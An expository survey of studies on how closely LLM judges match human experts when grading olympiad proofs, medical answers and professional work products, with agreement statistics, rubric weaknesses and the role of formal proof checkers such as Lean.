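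Testing judges on known errors avoids part of this uncertainty. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) started from correct solutions to the six problems of the 2025 US olympiad. For each new version, they drew a target mark between 0 and 7 and planted errors that should lower the solution to that mark. Two experts independently graded the 48 resulting solutions, then agreed on final marks. Their independent marks had a weighted kappa of 0.76, and were identical on 58% of solutions and within one point on 85%.

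None of the 20 models tested reached 0.76 when grading with standard prompts:

| Information given | Best weighted kappa, one grading | Best weighted kappa, average of 16 gradings |
|---|---|---|
| Marking scheme and reference solution | 0.64 (DeepSeek-V4-Flash, April 2026) | 0.69 (same model) |
| Neither | 0.51 (DeepSeek-V3.2, December 2025) | 0.53 (GPT-5 mini, August 2025) |

GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) reached 0.51 and 0.45 in single gradings with the marking scheme. The gap between 0.69 and 0.76 could be due to chance, since there were only 48 solutions to six problems. But the comparison favours the models, because 0.69 is the best of many results and the models only had to match the experts' final mark, not a second person's independent mark.

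One planted error concerns a problem about cupcakes in a circle. Each of n people scores every cupcake and can divide the circle into n groups of neighbouring cupcakes, with each group worth at least 1 to that person. The task is to prove that one can hand out the cupcakes so that everyone receives a total of at least 1 by their own scores.

The correct solution uses a graph that connects people to groups of cupcakes. It then applies Hall's theorem, which states that everyone can get a different item they are connected to if every set of k people is connected to at least k items in total. The faulty version connects people to single cupcakes instead.

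The solution fails when, for example, two people each score four cupcakes at 0.5. Each person can form two groups worth 1, so the problem's condition holds. But no single cupcake is worth 1 to anyone, so the graph has no edges and Hall's theorem cannot apply. The later steps build on this graph, and the experts gave the solution 0 out of 7.

Gemini 3 Pro deducted points for the wrong definition but gave full credit for the two later parts of the marking scheme, as if the graph had been right. This is the same mistake as giving four points out of five to the proof that 2 = 1. Over 16 attempts, its average mark was 5.25 and its most common mark was 6.

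A marking scheme can encourage such errors because it breaks the proof into separate items. The experts gave another solution to the cupcake problem 0. Kimi K2.5, an open model from early 2026, gave that solution an average of 0.69 without the scheme and 7 in all 16 attempts with the scheme. Stronger models usually benefited from the scheme, but it also made some of them more generous. On average, GPT-5 marked almost one point too low without the scheme and about one point too high with it.

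Repeated grading did little to improve Gemini 3 Pro's grades. In a solution to another problem, a deliberate error shifted the index of a sum by one, so the assumption needed for the next step no longer applied. The experts gave the solution 5 points. Gemini gave it 7 all 16 times, and at least one of those gradings noted the error but treated it as a typo. Gemini's 16 grades were identical for 38 of the 48 solutions, partly because Ospanov and colleagues had set the models to vary their output very little. More variation might have made the votes more useful.

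They had more success when they asked the model to write the best possible defence of each mark from 0 to 7 and then rate how well each defence held up. Gemini 3 Pro's weighted kappa rose from 0.45 to 0.63, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash's barely changed. Part of Gemini's gain may come from stricter marking, because the method breaks ties in favour of the lower mark. For the shifted sum, the defences of 5 and 7 received equal ratings, and Gemini gave the correct mark of 5 only because of this rule.

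### Majority and unanimous votes

A panel of different models is more likely to correct mistakes than one model asked repeatedly. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (Grayzel, August 2026) tested this with three cheap open models: GPT-OSS-120B (August 2025), DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Gemma 4 31B (both 2026). The models graded 1,000 solutions to 30 olympiad problems, with a reference solution but no marking scheme. Humans had marked the solutions from 0 to 7, and the 341 that scored at least 6 counted as passes.

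| Rule | Agreement with humans | Kappa | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash alone | 87.3% | 0.72 | 82% | 81% |
| GPT-OSS-120B alone | 84.2% | 0.67 | 72% | 89% |
| Gemma 4 31B alone | 80.1% | 0.60 | 64% | 95% |
| At least two of three pass | 86.3% | 0.71 | 74% | 91% |
| All three pass | 87.9% | 0.73 | 86% | 78% |

False passes lower precision, and rejected good solutions lower recall. Moving from a majority to a unanimous vote removed 62 false passes but rejected 46 more good solutions. Overall agreement hardly changed, so the better rule depends on which mistake is worse for the user. A developer who wants training examples of valid proofs may prefer unanimity, while one whose experts check every pass may prefer a majority vote.

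Unanimity among the three judges would be much stronger evidence if they erred independently. At their individual error rates, independent judges would all have wrongly passed only about three of the 659 solutions that humans failed, but these judges all passed 45. Of those, 32 were borderline solutions that humans had given 4 or 5 points, while the judges could only answer 0, 1, 6 or 7. The other 13 are still about four times as many as independence would predict.

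The 86% precision also depends on about a third of the solutions being good. The unanimous rule passed 78% of good solutions and 7% of bad ones. If a model attempted much harder problems and only 5% of its proofs were right, the same rates would give a precision of about 37%.

The trade-off was more consistent across datasets than the ranking of the rules. Grayzel predicted that unanimity would have the highest agreement on 600 solutions he had set aside, but it only tied with the other panels. Unanimity again had higher precision than the majority vote, both on those solutions and on a separate benchmark of 435 proofs. On that benchmark, Gemma was the strongest single judge and DeepSeek the weakest, the reverse of their earlier positions, so a developer can't assume that the best judge on one set of proofs will be the best on another.

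Newer and more expensive judges did not do better at pass/fail grading. On a sample of 200 solutions, the 2026 models Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with humans on 85.5% and 84%. GPT-OSS averaged 85.1% over four runs, at about a hundredth of the price of Opus. A judge that failed every solution would have scored 71.5%. The reference solution probably helped the cheap judges, since Grayzel cites another 2026 study in which cheap models trailed the best ones by about ten points when there was no reference solution. On this sample, though, the expensive judges matched the human ranking of solutions more closely, which matters when a developer needs grades rather than pass/fail decisions.

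Grayzel then had GPT-5.5, a still stronger model, regrade 40 solutions on which the unanimous panel and the humans disagreed, without showing it either verdict. It agreed with the humans on 22 and with the panel on 18. Many of these cases depended on questions that a stronger judge cannot settle unless the grading rules do, such as whether a contestant may cite a classical theorem without proving it.

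Panels can also divide the work by type of error. Sheng, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models*, used one judge to check the final answer and four others to look for a single flaw each. Against human labels, the judges for logical gaps and unjustified approximations reached F1 scores of 0.96, and the judge for arguments from special cases reached 0.91. Calculation errors are better checked by a program. The judge assigned to them reached an F1 score of 0.80, but its accuracy was only 71%, and the published rates imply that always giving the more common verdict would have scored about 75%.

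### When a proof checker replaces the rater

A program can check the whole proof if someone first translates it into a formal language. In Lean, a widely used proof checker, a small core program verifies that every step follows from earlier ones by fixed logical rules. Lean would reject the shifted sum that Gemini 3 Pro dismissed as a typing error, whether a grader considered it a slip or a serious mistake, because the assumption would no longer match the step that needs it.

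Once Lean accepts a complete proof, nobody needs to rate its steps, and two people who run the same file get the same verdict. Formal proof therefore provides an outside standard that agreement figures lack. But the verdict applies only to the proof in the file. An informal proof of the same theorem may reach the true conclusion through invalid steps. And a failed translation into Lean doesn't show that the informal proof was wrong, since the translator may have been unable to fill in a step that the author left out.

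In 2025, the main obstacle was translating proofs into formal language. Dekoninck and colleagues had people grade Gemini 2.5 Pro's ordinary-language proofs of problems from the Putnam, a US undergraduate competition, and almost 83% were correct. The best openly available formal prover they considered solved under 19% of the problems, though a private system that worked in many steps reached 50%. Formal provers have improved greatly since then, but in August 2026 Grayzel still expected people and models to grade most proofs in ordinary language until Lean covered the breadth of research mathematics.

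Even with a formal proof, a person still has to check that the formal statement says what was meant. The first problem of the 2025 US olympiad shows how easily this can go wrong. It fixes two positive integers k and d and asks for a proof that some number N exists such that, for every odd n > N, all digits of nᵏ in base 2n are greater than d. The order of "some N" and "every n" is essential:

- Intended: there is an N such that, for every odd n, if n > N then all the digits are greater than d.
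- Faulty: for every odd n there is an N such that, if n > N, then all the digits are greater than d.

In the faulty version, N may depend on n, so one can choose N = n. The condition n > N is then never true, so the statement holds regardless of the digits. Lean would accept this short proof because it is valid, even though it proves the wrong statement.

Definitions can cause the same trouble. Lean's subtraction on natural numbers gives 0 whenever the usual answer would be negative, so 3 − 5 equals 0, and a formula copied from a textbook may change its meaning. Checking a statement and its definitions usually takes much less time than checking a long proof, but it requires someone who understands both the mathematics and the formal language. A developer could also give this job to a model judge, but would need to know how often it misses a mistranslation.

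## Medical answers graded by physicians and by models

Physicians disagree about medical answers much more often than olympiad graders disagree about proofs. In the Open Proof Corpus, two graders disagreed on about one proof in ten. On HealthBench, a set of 5,000 realistic health conversations that OpenAI published in 2025, physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases, although they only had to decide whether an answer met one written criterion. OpenAI released the individual verdicts, so other researchers could study where the disagreement comes from and how closely a model judge could ever match physicians.

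### How HealthBench grades an answer

Each HealthBench conversation ends with a message from the user, and the model under test writes the reply. Physicians wrote a rubric for every conversation and gave each criterion between −10 and 10 points. *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna et al., 2026) uses HealthBench to grade the AI summaries in Google's search results and quotes two of its criteria. An answer gains 7 points for stating that antibiotics do not treat viral infections and loses 8 for recommending a double dose of warfarin, a blood thinner, after a missed dose.

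A model judge, GPT-4.1 from April 2025, reads the conversation, the answer and one criterion at a time, and decides whether the answer meets the criterion. The score is the sum of the points for the criteria met, divided by the highest possible total. Suppose a rubric has three positive criteria worth 7, 5 and 8 points, and a negative one that deducts 8 points for a mistake. An answer that meets the 7-point and 5-point criteria but makes the mistake gets 4 of 20 points, or 20%. In Agnoli and colleagues' sample, the typical question had 12 criteria, and about 30% of all criteria described content to avoid.

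### GPT-4.1 and physicians as graders

OpenAI tested GPT-4.1 as a judge by having physicians grade answers on 34 criteria that many conversations share. GPT-4.1 reached a macro-F1 of 0.709 against the physicians' verdicts, which OpenAI described as roughly the level of agreement between physicians. Agnoli and colleagues repeated the check on a random sample of 3,000 graded answers and got 0.707 for GPT-4.1 and 0.681 for physicians.

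The physicians marked 77% of the criteria as met. A judge that marked every criterion as met would therefore agree with them about as often as they agree with each other, but its macro-F1 would be only 0.44. When two raters mark the same number of criteria as met, macro-F1 equals (1 + kappa) / 2, so the physicians' macro-F1 of 0.681 corresponds to a kappa of about 0.36, and GPT-4.1's 0.707 to about 0.41.

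The check covers only the criteria shared across conversations. In Agnoli and colleagues' sample, 85% of the criteria were each written by physicians for a single conversation, and such criteria make up most of a HealthBench score. GPT-4.1 may grade them better or worse than it grades the shared ones.

### What a variance decomposition does

Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analyzed 60,896 verdicts by 186 physicians on 29,511 cases. A case is one criterion applied to one answer. They counted "met" as 1 and "not met" as 0, measured how much these numbers vary overall, and split the variation into parts using this model:

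verdict = overall average + physician's leniency + criterion's easiness + remainder

If one physician passes 85% of comparable cases and another passes 70%, the model counts the difference as variation between physicians. If nearly every answer meets one criterion and few meet another, that difference counts as variation between criteria. The remainder is the variation that neither physicians nor criteria explain.

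| Part | Variance | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Physician | 0.0043 | 2.4% |
| Criterion | 0.0286 | 15.8% |
| Remainder | 0.1477 | 81.8% |

A physician's pass rate typically differs from the average by about 7 percentage points (the square root of the variance), and a criterion's by about 17. Unusually strict or lenient physicians are therefore not the main source of disagreement. When Borgohain and Mariathas removed the votes of the seven most extreme graders, the disagreement rate fell by only 0.06 points.

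They overstate the noise in the physicians' judgments by attributing all of the remaining 81.8% to it. Their statistical model has no separate term for the case, so the remainder also includes real differences in whether answers meet a criterion. The disagreement rate allows a rough correction. With 0/1 verdicts, the variance between physicians on the same case is half the rate at which two of them disagree, or about 0.11. Case-specific disagreement is therefore roughly 60% of the total variance, which leaves a little over 20% for differences between answers that both physicians recognized.

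Borgohain and Mariathas also tested what predicts whether physicians will disagree on a case. The criterion explained only 3.6–6.9% of the variation in disagreement, and none of 300 comparisons between pairs of medical specialties showed a significant difference. A classifier using features such as answer length did little better than chance, and one using a numerical representation of the full text did no better than chance. A developer therefore can't easily identify contested cases in advance and send only those to a panel.

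Some physicians may also have graded a case differently if they had seen it again, but none graded the same case twice, so their consistency is unknown. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists who reviewed the same atypical breast biopsies a second time repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time. If the HealthBench physicians were similarly inconsistent, much of their disagreement with each other would be noise rather than a difference in clinical judgment.

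### Borderline answers and missing context

Physicians mostly agreed on clearly good and clearly bad answers but split on borderline ones. This pattern is partly arithmetic, because two physicians are most likely to disagree when about half of all physicians would pass the answer. Borgohain and Mariathas also measured an answer's quality by its pass rate, which comes from the same verdicts as the disagreement. When they left out the case being examined, the pattern remained but explained only 3% of the variation.

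Information missing from the user's question also mattered. For 711 conversations, physicians had separately recorded what kind of uncertainty the question involved.

| Uncertainty in the question | Cases | Physicians disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,730 | 13.2% |
| Only true medical ambiguity | 2,376 | 13.4% |
| Missing context or ambiguous wording | 3,420 | 28.0% |

The odds of disagreement are the chance that physicians disagree divided by the chance that they agree. They are 0.39 in the last row and 0.15 in the first, so missing context or ambiguous wording multiplies the odds by 2.55. True medical ambiguity has almost no effect, with a factor of 1.01. A separate label for insufficient context alone gives a factor of 1.56.

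Suppose a parent asks how much fever medicine to give a child but doesn't mention the child's weight. One physician might pass an answer that gives the usual range, while another might fail it because it doesn't include a question about weight. But if the evidence for a treatment is mixed, both can agree that a good answer should mention this.

The result may be narrow. The labelled cases probably all come from HealthBench's conversations about responding under uncertainty, since physicians disagreed in 19.2% of cases across all three groups, the same rate as for that theme. Its criteria are mostly about how an answer handles uncertainty, so two physicians who would treat a patient differently could still agree that an answer was suitably cautious. Better questions could also reduce disagreement only to a limited extent. If complete information brought the 28% down to 13%, overall disagreement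 in these cases would fall from 19% to 13%.

Model judges can be too lenient when information is missing. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) compared four model judges with two independent clinicians on 50 such items. All four judges rated responses as appropriate more often than the stricter clinician did, by 14 to 32 percentage points. The gap was smaller against the more lenient clinician, and the kappa between the two clinicians was only 0.47.

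### The highest score a judge could reach

When two physicians split, any verdict by a judge matches one of them and contradicts the other. Borgohain and Mariathas argue that this is the main reason GPT-4.1 scored only 0.709. But the disagreement rate does not determine how high a judge could score, because very different situations can produce the same 22.5%:

- Physicians all agree on 55% of cases and are evenly divided on the other 45%. No judge can then match an individual physician more than 77.5% of the time.
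- On every case, 87% of physicians would give the same verdict. A judge that always found the majority verdict would match an individual physician 87% of the time.

If GPT-4.1 passed about as many items as the physicians did, its macro-F1 corresponds to a raw agreement of about 79%. That could be close to the limit or eight points below it. The data are not enough to determine which, because 94% of the cases have only two graders. A developer would learn much more about the limit from ten physicians grading a few hundred cases than from two grading thousands.

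The choice of reference can change a judge's score even more. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* cites a judge that agreed with at least one expert on 83% of items but with the majority on only 51%. When experts disagree, a judge has a good chance of matching one of them whatever it answers.

### Physician agreement in Japan, China and Germany

Hisada, Orimo and colleagues (2026) adapted 79 HealthBench conversations to Japanese medicine for *JHealthBench-L* and had two physicians grade the same answers. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) built *ClinConsensus*, a Chinese benchmark with 30 criteria per case, and separate groups of 90 and 45 physicians graded answers by 11 models. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026), ten physicians judged whether answers were correct.

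| Data | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 77.5% | 0.36 |
| Japan, 911 verdicts | 75.6% | 0.51 |
| China, 82,500 verdicts | 77% | 0.54 |
| Germany, average over pairs of physicians | 84.1% | 0.61 |

The kappas for HealthBench and the Chinese data, and the raw agreement for the Chinese data, are calculated from published rates. Physicians agreed on about three-quarters of the criteria in HealthBench, the Japanese data and the Chinese data. HealthBench's kappa is lower mostly because physicians marked a high share of criteria as met, which raises the agreement expected by chance to 65%. The German physicians agreed more often, but they judged a different question, whether the answer was correct.

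In China, agreement also depended on which model had written the answers. Macro-F1 between the two groups was 0.837 for answers by DeepSeek V3.2, 0.715 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.706 for Kimi K2.5. Low-agreement cases often involved plausible answers that left something important implicit, such as when to seek emergency care. As with the borderline answers in HealthBench, physicians had to decide how much to infer from the text.

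Hisada and colleagues' results suggest that the best model judges were about as good as a physician at applying these criteria, but not that they were better. All nine judge configurations they tested, including recent models, had F1 scores between 0.795 and 0.851, compared with 0.756 between two physicians. These scores aren't directly comparable, because the judges were scored against the final labels, after a review team had settled the physicians' disagreements. If the team kept every verdict on which the two physicians agreed and sided with one of them on every split, the average physician matched the final labels about 88% of the time. The best judge's kappa of 0.70 implies about 85%. This second comparison favors the physicians, because their own verdicts went into the final labels.

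More capable models were not always better judges. Qwen3.8-27B, a small open model, scored 0.851 and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 0.850, while GPT-6.1 Sol came last at 0.795. Letting Qwen reason before each verdict lowered its score to about 0.82. Qwen also changed 7.3% of its verdicts when it regraded the same answers on the same criteria.

In the Chinese data, GPT-5.1's agreement with the two physician groups averaged 0.759, close to the 0.772 between the groups. But GPT-5.1 was much stricter, marking 37% of criteria as met, while the physician groups marked 51% and 54%. An open model with 8 billion parameters reached 0.826 after training on physicians' verdicts. Zheng and colleagues tested it on answers from models that were not in its training data, but apparently on the same 250 cases, so it may partly have learned how these physicians interpret these criteria.

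### Rwandan clinicians and five model judges

A study from Rwanda used general criteria instead of a separate rubric for each question, and its LLM judges did worse. *Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge* (Williams, Rutunda and colleagues, 2026, *npj Digital Medicine*) used questions from community health workers and answers from five language models and local clinicians. Six Rwandan clinicians graded a sample of 524 question–answer pairs from 1 to 5 on 11 criteria, such as agreement with medical consensus, omission of important information and understanding of the local context. Each "pair" appears to be a question with all six of its answers, since the article mentions about 3,000 graded responses.

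Five models from 2025 graded the same responses. A model matched the clinicians on a criterion if there was at least a 95% probability that its expected score was within 0.2 points of theirs. Claude Opus 4.1 matched them on 4 of the 11 criteria, and the other models matched them on 0 to 3. Gemini 2.5 Pro was too lenient on 8 criteria, and GPT-5 was too strict on 8.

This test compares average scores, so a judge can pass it while disagreeing with clinicians about individual answers. The agreement on individual answers was low:

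| Who is compared | Average weighted kappa |
|---|---|
| Two clinicians | 0.32 |
| Two model judges | 0.53 |
| A model judge and a clinician | 0.22 |

The clinicians had already discussed every difference of more than one point, so their independent grades probably agreed even less. Whether the models agreed with one another more than the clinicians did depends on the statistic. By Krippendorff's alpha, which measures agreement across each group as a whole, the clinicians agreed slightly more than the models (0.55 versus 0.50).

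No model judge matched the clinicians on demographic bias. The models gave almost every response a perfect score, while the clinicians found bias in some. Local knowledge may have helped the clinicians notice it. Williams and colleagues suggest that adding Rwandan guidelines and more local context to the prompt might narrow the gap between judges and clinicians overall. They also note that they had no independent standard of correctness, so some disagreements may be the clinicians' mistakes.

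Combining judges helped a little. A weighted average of Claude, Gemini and the medical model MedGemma matched the clinicians on five criteria. But Williams and colleagues chose the weights to fit the clinicians' scores on the same data, so the average may match less well on new answers. An equally weighted average of all five judges matched the clinicians on only one criterion.

The model judges' main advantage was their price. Claude, the most expensive of them, cost about $0.12 per response, while a clinician's evaluation cost $9.17, about 75 times as much.

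Most judges were also less accurate when they graded in Kinyarwanda, Rwanda's national language. The gap between their scores and the clinicians' grew by 0.24 points for MedGemma and 0.12 for GPT-5, but only 0.05 for Claude.

### Why the task matters

Model judges do much better when the task is narrow. In *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge*, a model judge sorted AI answers to patients' questions about surgery into four defined categories. It agreed with the physicians' reference labels on 93.1% of answers, with a kappa of 0.85.

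Model graders can do well on diagnosis too. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) reports that a panel of models matched the original expert panels more closely than a second human panel did. But the second панel regraded only 30 cases, while the models were compared on 300, so the difference may be partly luck.

A model's agreement with physicians on one medical task is weak evidence that it will agree with them on another. In *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (2026), Claude agreed with physicians slightly more than physicians agreed with one another on two sets of cases (82% against 77%, and 91% against 88%), but no model reached the physicians' level on all five tasks. GPT-5 scored answers to one set of diagnostic cases 15 points lower than physicians did, yet it gave the highest scores of three judges on another set. Adjusting GPT-5's pass mark to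 fit one task could therefore make it less accurate on the other.

### Errors that the criteria do not mention

Even a judge that applies every criterion correctly can give a bad answer a high score if the criteria are incomplete or wrong. Hisada and colleagues found HealthBench criteria that deducted 8 points for desirable first-aid advice, and a rubric that both rewarded and penalized stopping the same medication. Translation caused further problems. In one chest-pain case, Claude Opus 5.5 told the user to call 119, the correct ambulance number in Japan. The answer scored 51% on the translated rubric, which required Brazilian emergency numbers, and 84% after physicians had adapted the rubric to Japan.

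*When Rubrics Fail* (Farrow, Li and colleagues, September 2026) tested how often rubrics miss serious errors. It used answers that OpenAI's o3 had written to questions from HealthBench and two other medical benchmarks. Another model inserted a single error into each answer and left the rest unchanged. The 13 types of error included wrong doses, missed drug interactions and invented studies. A model judge then graded both versions with the benchmark's own criteria.

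The most common result on all three benchmarks was a tie, meaning the error did not change the score. Counting ties as half a win, the original won 59.9% of the comparisons on HealthBench, compared with 50% expected by chance. The original scored higher in a majority of pairs for only three of the 13 types.

Twelve clinical reviewers assessed these errors in 117 pairs from HealthBench, with two reviewers for each pair. In 80% of the reviews, they judged that the error would change the diagnosis or treatment. They were especially consistent about wrong doses and wrong thresholds for treatment, which were among the errors the rubrics caught least often. In one of Farrow and colleagues' examples, a dose a hundred times too high left the score practically unchanged. A criterion such as "recommends the right drug" is still met when the dose is wrong, so the error lowers the score only if another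 criterion mentions the dose.

Farrow and colleagues regraded 2,039 of the HealthBench pairs with both Gemini 3.1 Pro and GLM 5.2, and ties remained the most common result for each grader. The graders' verdicts differed, however, especially on general criteria. A separate test on 490 pairs of correct and false medical answers helps explain why. Results depended heavily on the grader under a general rubric, which left the grader to supply the medical knowledge, and varied much less between graders when the criteria named the relevant facts. Removing those criteria raised ties on the hardest pairs from 4% to 39%.

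High agreement between physicians and a model on HealthBench's criteria would not show that the criteria miss a dangerous dose. A physician reading the whole answer might notice the dose, but could not report it if asked only to record whether each criterion is met.

Asking judges for a broader verdict doesn't reliably help either. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (2026) tested whether model judges could identify incomplete medical answers. The best, GPT-5 mini, ranked a complete answer above an incomplete one only 66% of the time, against 50% by chance. To catch 90% of the incomplete answers, clinicians would still have had to review more than 90% of all answers. When a judge and a clinician both called an answer incomplete, they named the same main omission in only 25% of cases and entirely different concerns in 30%. A developer who used the judge's explanation to improve the answer would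 often have added the wrong information.

Checking claims against outside sources caught many of the errors that the criteria had missed. Farrow and colleagues applied this check to 380 pairs with tied scores. In about 78% of the pairs, it identified the inserted error as a factual claim and found no support for it. But it also flagged claims in 55% of the original answers, and nobody verified how many of those claims were wrong. Until someone does, a physician would still have to review most of the flagged answers.

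## Professional work products compared by experts and by models

The HealthBench physicians judged short answers one criterion at a time. For longer work, such as a financial model or a slide deck, OpenAI had experts choose the better of two finished products. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, written by professionals with an average of 14 years of experience. Each task would take an expert about seven hours. In one task, the concierge team of a private golf club in Hawaii needs a formatted PDF of its procedures for managing reservations.

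On the 220 tasks that OpenAI made public, experts from the relevant occupation compared AI models' work with a human professional's. They read the request and the reference files, ranked the unlabeled work products and explained their choice. A comparison took over an hour on average, compared with less than two minutes per question on MT-Bench. Each model did every task three times and three experts graded each result, for a total of 1,980 comparisons per model. At an hour each, these would take about 2,000 hours of expert time, or somewhat less where an expert ranked several products at once.

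The experts may sometimes have guessed who made a product, because OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude tended to write in the first person, and Grok occasionally mentioned its own name. The experts also had to weigh several qualities against each other. Claude Opus 4.1 did best overall and was particularly good at layout, while GPT-5 was better at following instructions and calculating correctly. Two experts could notice the same strengths and still choose differently if one cared more about the numbers and the other about whether the slides were ready for a client.

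### What a five-point gap means

OpenAI also trained a grader based on GPT-5 to make the same comparisons. A verdict counts as 1 if the rater prefers the AI model's product, 0 if the rater prefers the human's, and 0.5 for a tie. If H is an expert's verdict and A is the grader's, their agreement on a pair is

1 − |H − A|

Two judges agree fully if they give the same verdict, not at all if they choose opposite winners, and by half if one chooses a winner and the other calls a tie. On average, the grader agreed with experts 65.7% of the time, and experts agreed with each other 70.8% of the time. Patwardhan and colleagues describe the grader as only 5% below the experts.

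The gap looks larger after correcting for chance. Two raters who ignore the products agree 50% of the time if ties are rare and both sides win equally often. If ties are as common as wins for each side, the raters give the same verdict on a third of pairs, differ by half a point on four-ninths and pick opposite winners on two-ninths. Counting each half-point difference as half an agreement, their agreement is 1/3 + 0.5 × 4/9, or about 56%.

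| Agreement expected by chance | Experts above chance | Grader above chance | Share of experts' agreement above chance that the grader lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20.8 points | 15.7 points | 25% |
| 56% | 15.2 points | 10.1 points | 33% |

Beyond chance, the grader therefore reaches a quarter to a third less agreement than experts do. The shortfall could be larger, because experts preferred the human product in more than half of the comparisons even for the best model, and chance agreement is higher when one side wins more often. If the human product won 70% of the time and there were no ties, chance agreement would be 58% and the shortfall would be 40%.

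The half credit for ties also makes it easy to score well under the formula. If a third of the experts' verdicts were ties, a grader that called every pair a tie would score 67%, slightly more than the real grader. Ties were probably less common than that, but a developer should check how often a grader gives each verdict before relying on its agreement score.

Weighted kappa was designed for ordered verdicts such as these, though Patwardhan and colleagues consider kappa less suitable here because of the order. With weights proportional to the distance between verdicts, it uses the same measure of agreement as their formula. Under the two assumptions in the table, weighted kappa would be 0.34–0.42 between experts and 0.23–0.31 between the grader and an expert.

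Replacing a panel of experts with the grader would lose more accuracy than replacing a single expert. Suppose that every pair has a better product, nobody calls a tie, and raters err independently. The published figures then imply that an expert is right about 82% of the time and the grader about 74%. The majority of three experts, the number GDPval used for each product, would be right just over 90% of the time. These figures are only a rough guide because real experts also disagree when their priorities differ.

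### Products the grader could not judge

The grader agreed with experts less often on work by OpenAI's stronger models. Patwardhan and colleagues link this to models' tendency to favor their own output. A developer who used the grader to compare an OpenAI model with a competitor's could therefore rank them wrongly, even if the grader's average agreement were acceptable.

Experts agreed most with each other, and with the grader, on weak models. As on MT-Bench, unequal pairs are easier to judge. Also, when most verdicts favor the same side, raters agree more often by chance. High agreement on weak models therefore does not show that the grader is reliable on strong ones.

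The 65.7% figure excludes 12 of the 220 tasks because the grader could not judge them or was unlikely to judge them reliably. Some required internet access, which the grader lacked, and three software tasks required programming languages other than Python. The grader also had trouble with sounds other than speech, so it could not properly assess some audio work. Missing fonts changed how some human products looked, which could have made them look worse to the grader than to the experts.

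OpenAI released the grader as an experimental service and still recommends comparison by experts. The grader dates from 2025, and a newer model with better tools would probably handle more of the files, but better tools would not settle how to weigh a good layout against a calculation error.

### Checking one criterion at a time

A much newer grader agreed with experts far more closely by answering a different kind of question. *MKA* (Singh, Yogin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind benchmark published in November, tested AI agents on 200 professional tasks that depend on drawings, maps, scans and other images. In one task, the agent traces staff movements between 15 departments across two charts and produces a workbook that ranks the results. Experts wrote a rubric for each task, with an average of 71 pass/fail criteria, each weighted from 1 to 5.

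The grader was an agent based on OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna. It could view the rendered pages, run code to inspect spreadsheet formulas, and record a verdict on each criterion. It was not given the input files, because each criterion stated the expected value or property. To check the grader, Singh and colleagues had three experts independently grade one product from each of 50 tasks. Unlike the grader, the experts had the input files, so the test could have exposed criteria that were unclear or incomplete without them.

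| | GDPval | MKA |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict | Better product overall | Pass or fail on one criterion |
| Two experts agree | 70.8% | 99.8% |
| Grader and expert agree | 65.7% | 96.2% |
| Expected by chance | 50–56% | 57.6% |
| Share of experts' agreement above chance that the grader lacks | 25–33% | 9% |

The MKA grader's kappa was 0.91, higher than that of any model judge of proofs or medical answers in the previous two sections. But the grader disagreed with the experts on 3.8% of verdicts, about 19 times as often as the experts disagreed with each other (0.2%). Because the experts agreed so consistently, the grader's disagreements are very unlikely to reflect different but reasonable views.

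When the grader erred, it was usually too generous. It passed 7.1% of the criteria that most experts had marked as failed, and failed 2.1% of those they had marked as passed. Some false passes occurred when a product mentioned the right value but gave a different one as its answer. Some false failures occurred because the grader required exact wording, or read the code of an interactive page without running it.

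Such error rates have little effect on an average over many criteria, and the grader's scores for whole products correlated with the experts' at 0.97. The errors matter much more if a product must meet every criterion. If each of 71 criteria had an independent 2.1% chance of a false failure, a flawless product would get a perfect score only 22% of the time. Singh and colleagues therefore do not report how often agents satisfy the whole rubric.

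The study also tested the grader under favorable conditions. The researchers kept only criteria with a weight of 3 or more, about half of the full rubrics, to focus on substantive facts, figures and structure. They also removed some redundant criteria that high-scoring products had passed, to better balance passes and failures. They caution that the 96.2% may not hold for minor formatting checks.

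### Who chooses the criteria and their weights

Criteria make a long piece of work easier to judge. An expert giving an overall preference has to find the errors, decide how serious they are and weigh them against the strengths, while an expert checking whether cell D14 contains 4.2 million only has to look at that cell. A developer can also trace a disagreement to one criterion and correct either the verdict or the wording, whereas two opposite overall preferences may not show why the judges disagreed.

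But somebody still has to decide which criteria belong on the list and how much each one counts. Suppose two consultants compare reports A and B and agree on every criterion. A has the right figures but an untidy layout, B has wrong figures but a tidy layout, and the two reports make equally good recommendations.

| Criterion | A | B | First consultant's weight | Second consultant's weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
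| Figures are correct | Pass | Fail | 5 | 2 |
| Recommendation follows from the analysis | Pass | Pass | 3 | 3 |
| Layout is ready for the client | Fail | Pass | 2 | 5 |

With the first consultant's weights, report A gets 8 points out of 10 and report B gets 5. With the second consultant's weights, B gets 8 and A gets 5. The consultants agree completely on the criteria but prefer different reports. If a rubric contains only one set of weights, the data will not include this disagreement.

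In MKA, one expert wrote each rubric and a second reviewed the task. The experts who later agreed on 99.8% of verdicts were applying rubrics that others had written, so their agreement shows that the criteria are clear, but not that another expert would have chosen the same criteria or weights.

Weighted scoring can also penalize one mistake several times. About 30% of MKA's criteria depend on other criteria in the same task. If an agent misreads a value in a chart, it may fail the criterion for that value and also the criteria for the total and the recommendation based on it, and each failure lowers the weighted score. An expert comparing two whole products might treat the misreading as one error, or as reason enough to reject the work.

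Results on GDPval suggest that the two approaches can differ widely. Its public tasks have expert-written rubrics, and Singh and colleagues used their own grader to apply these to work by Gemini 4 Carbon. The agent scored 88.1% when it could view images and 88.2% when it could not. The researchers conclude that most of the important information in GDPval's files is available as text.

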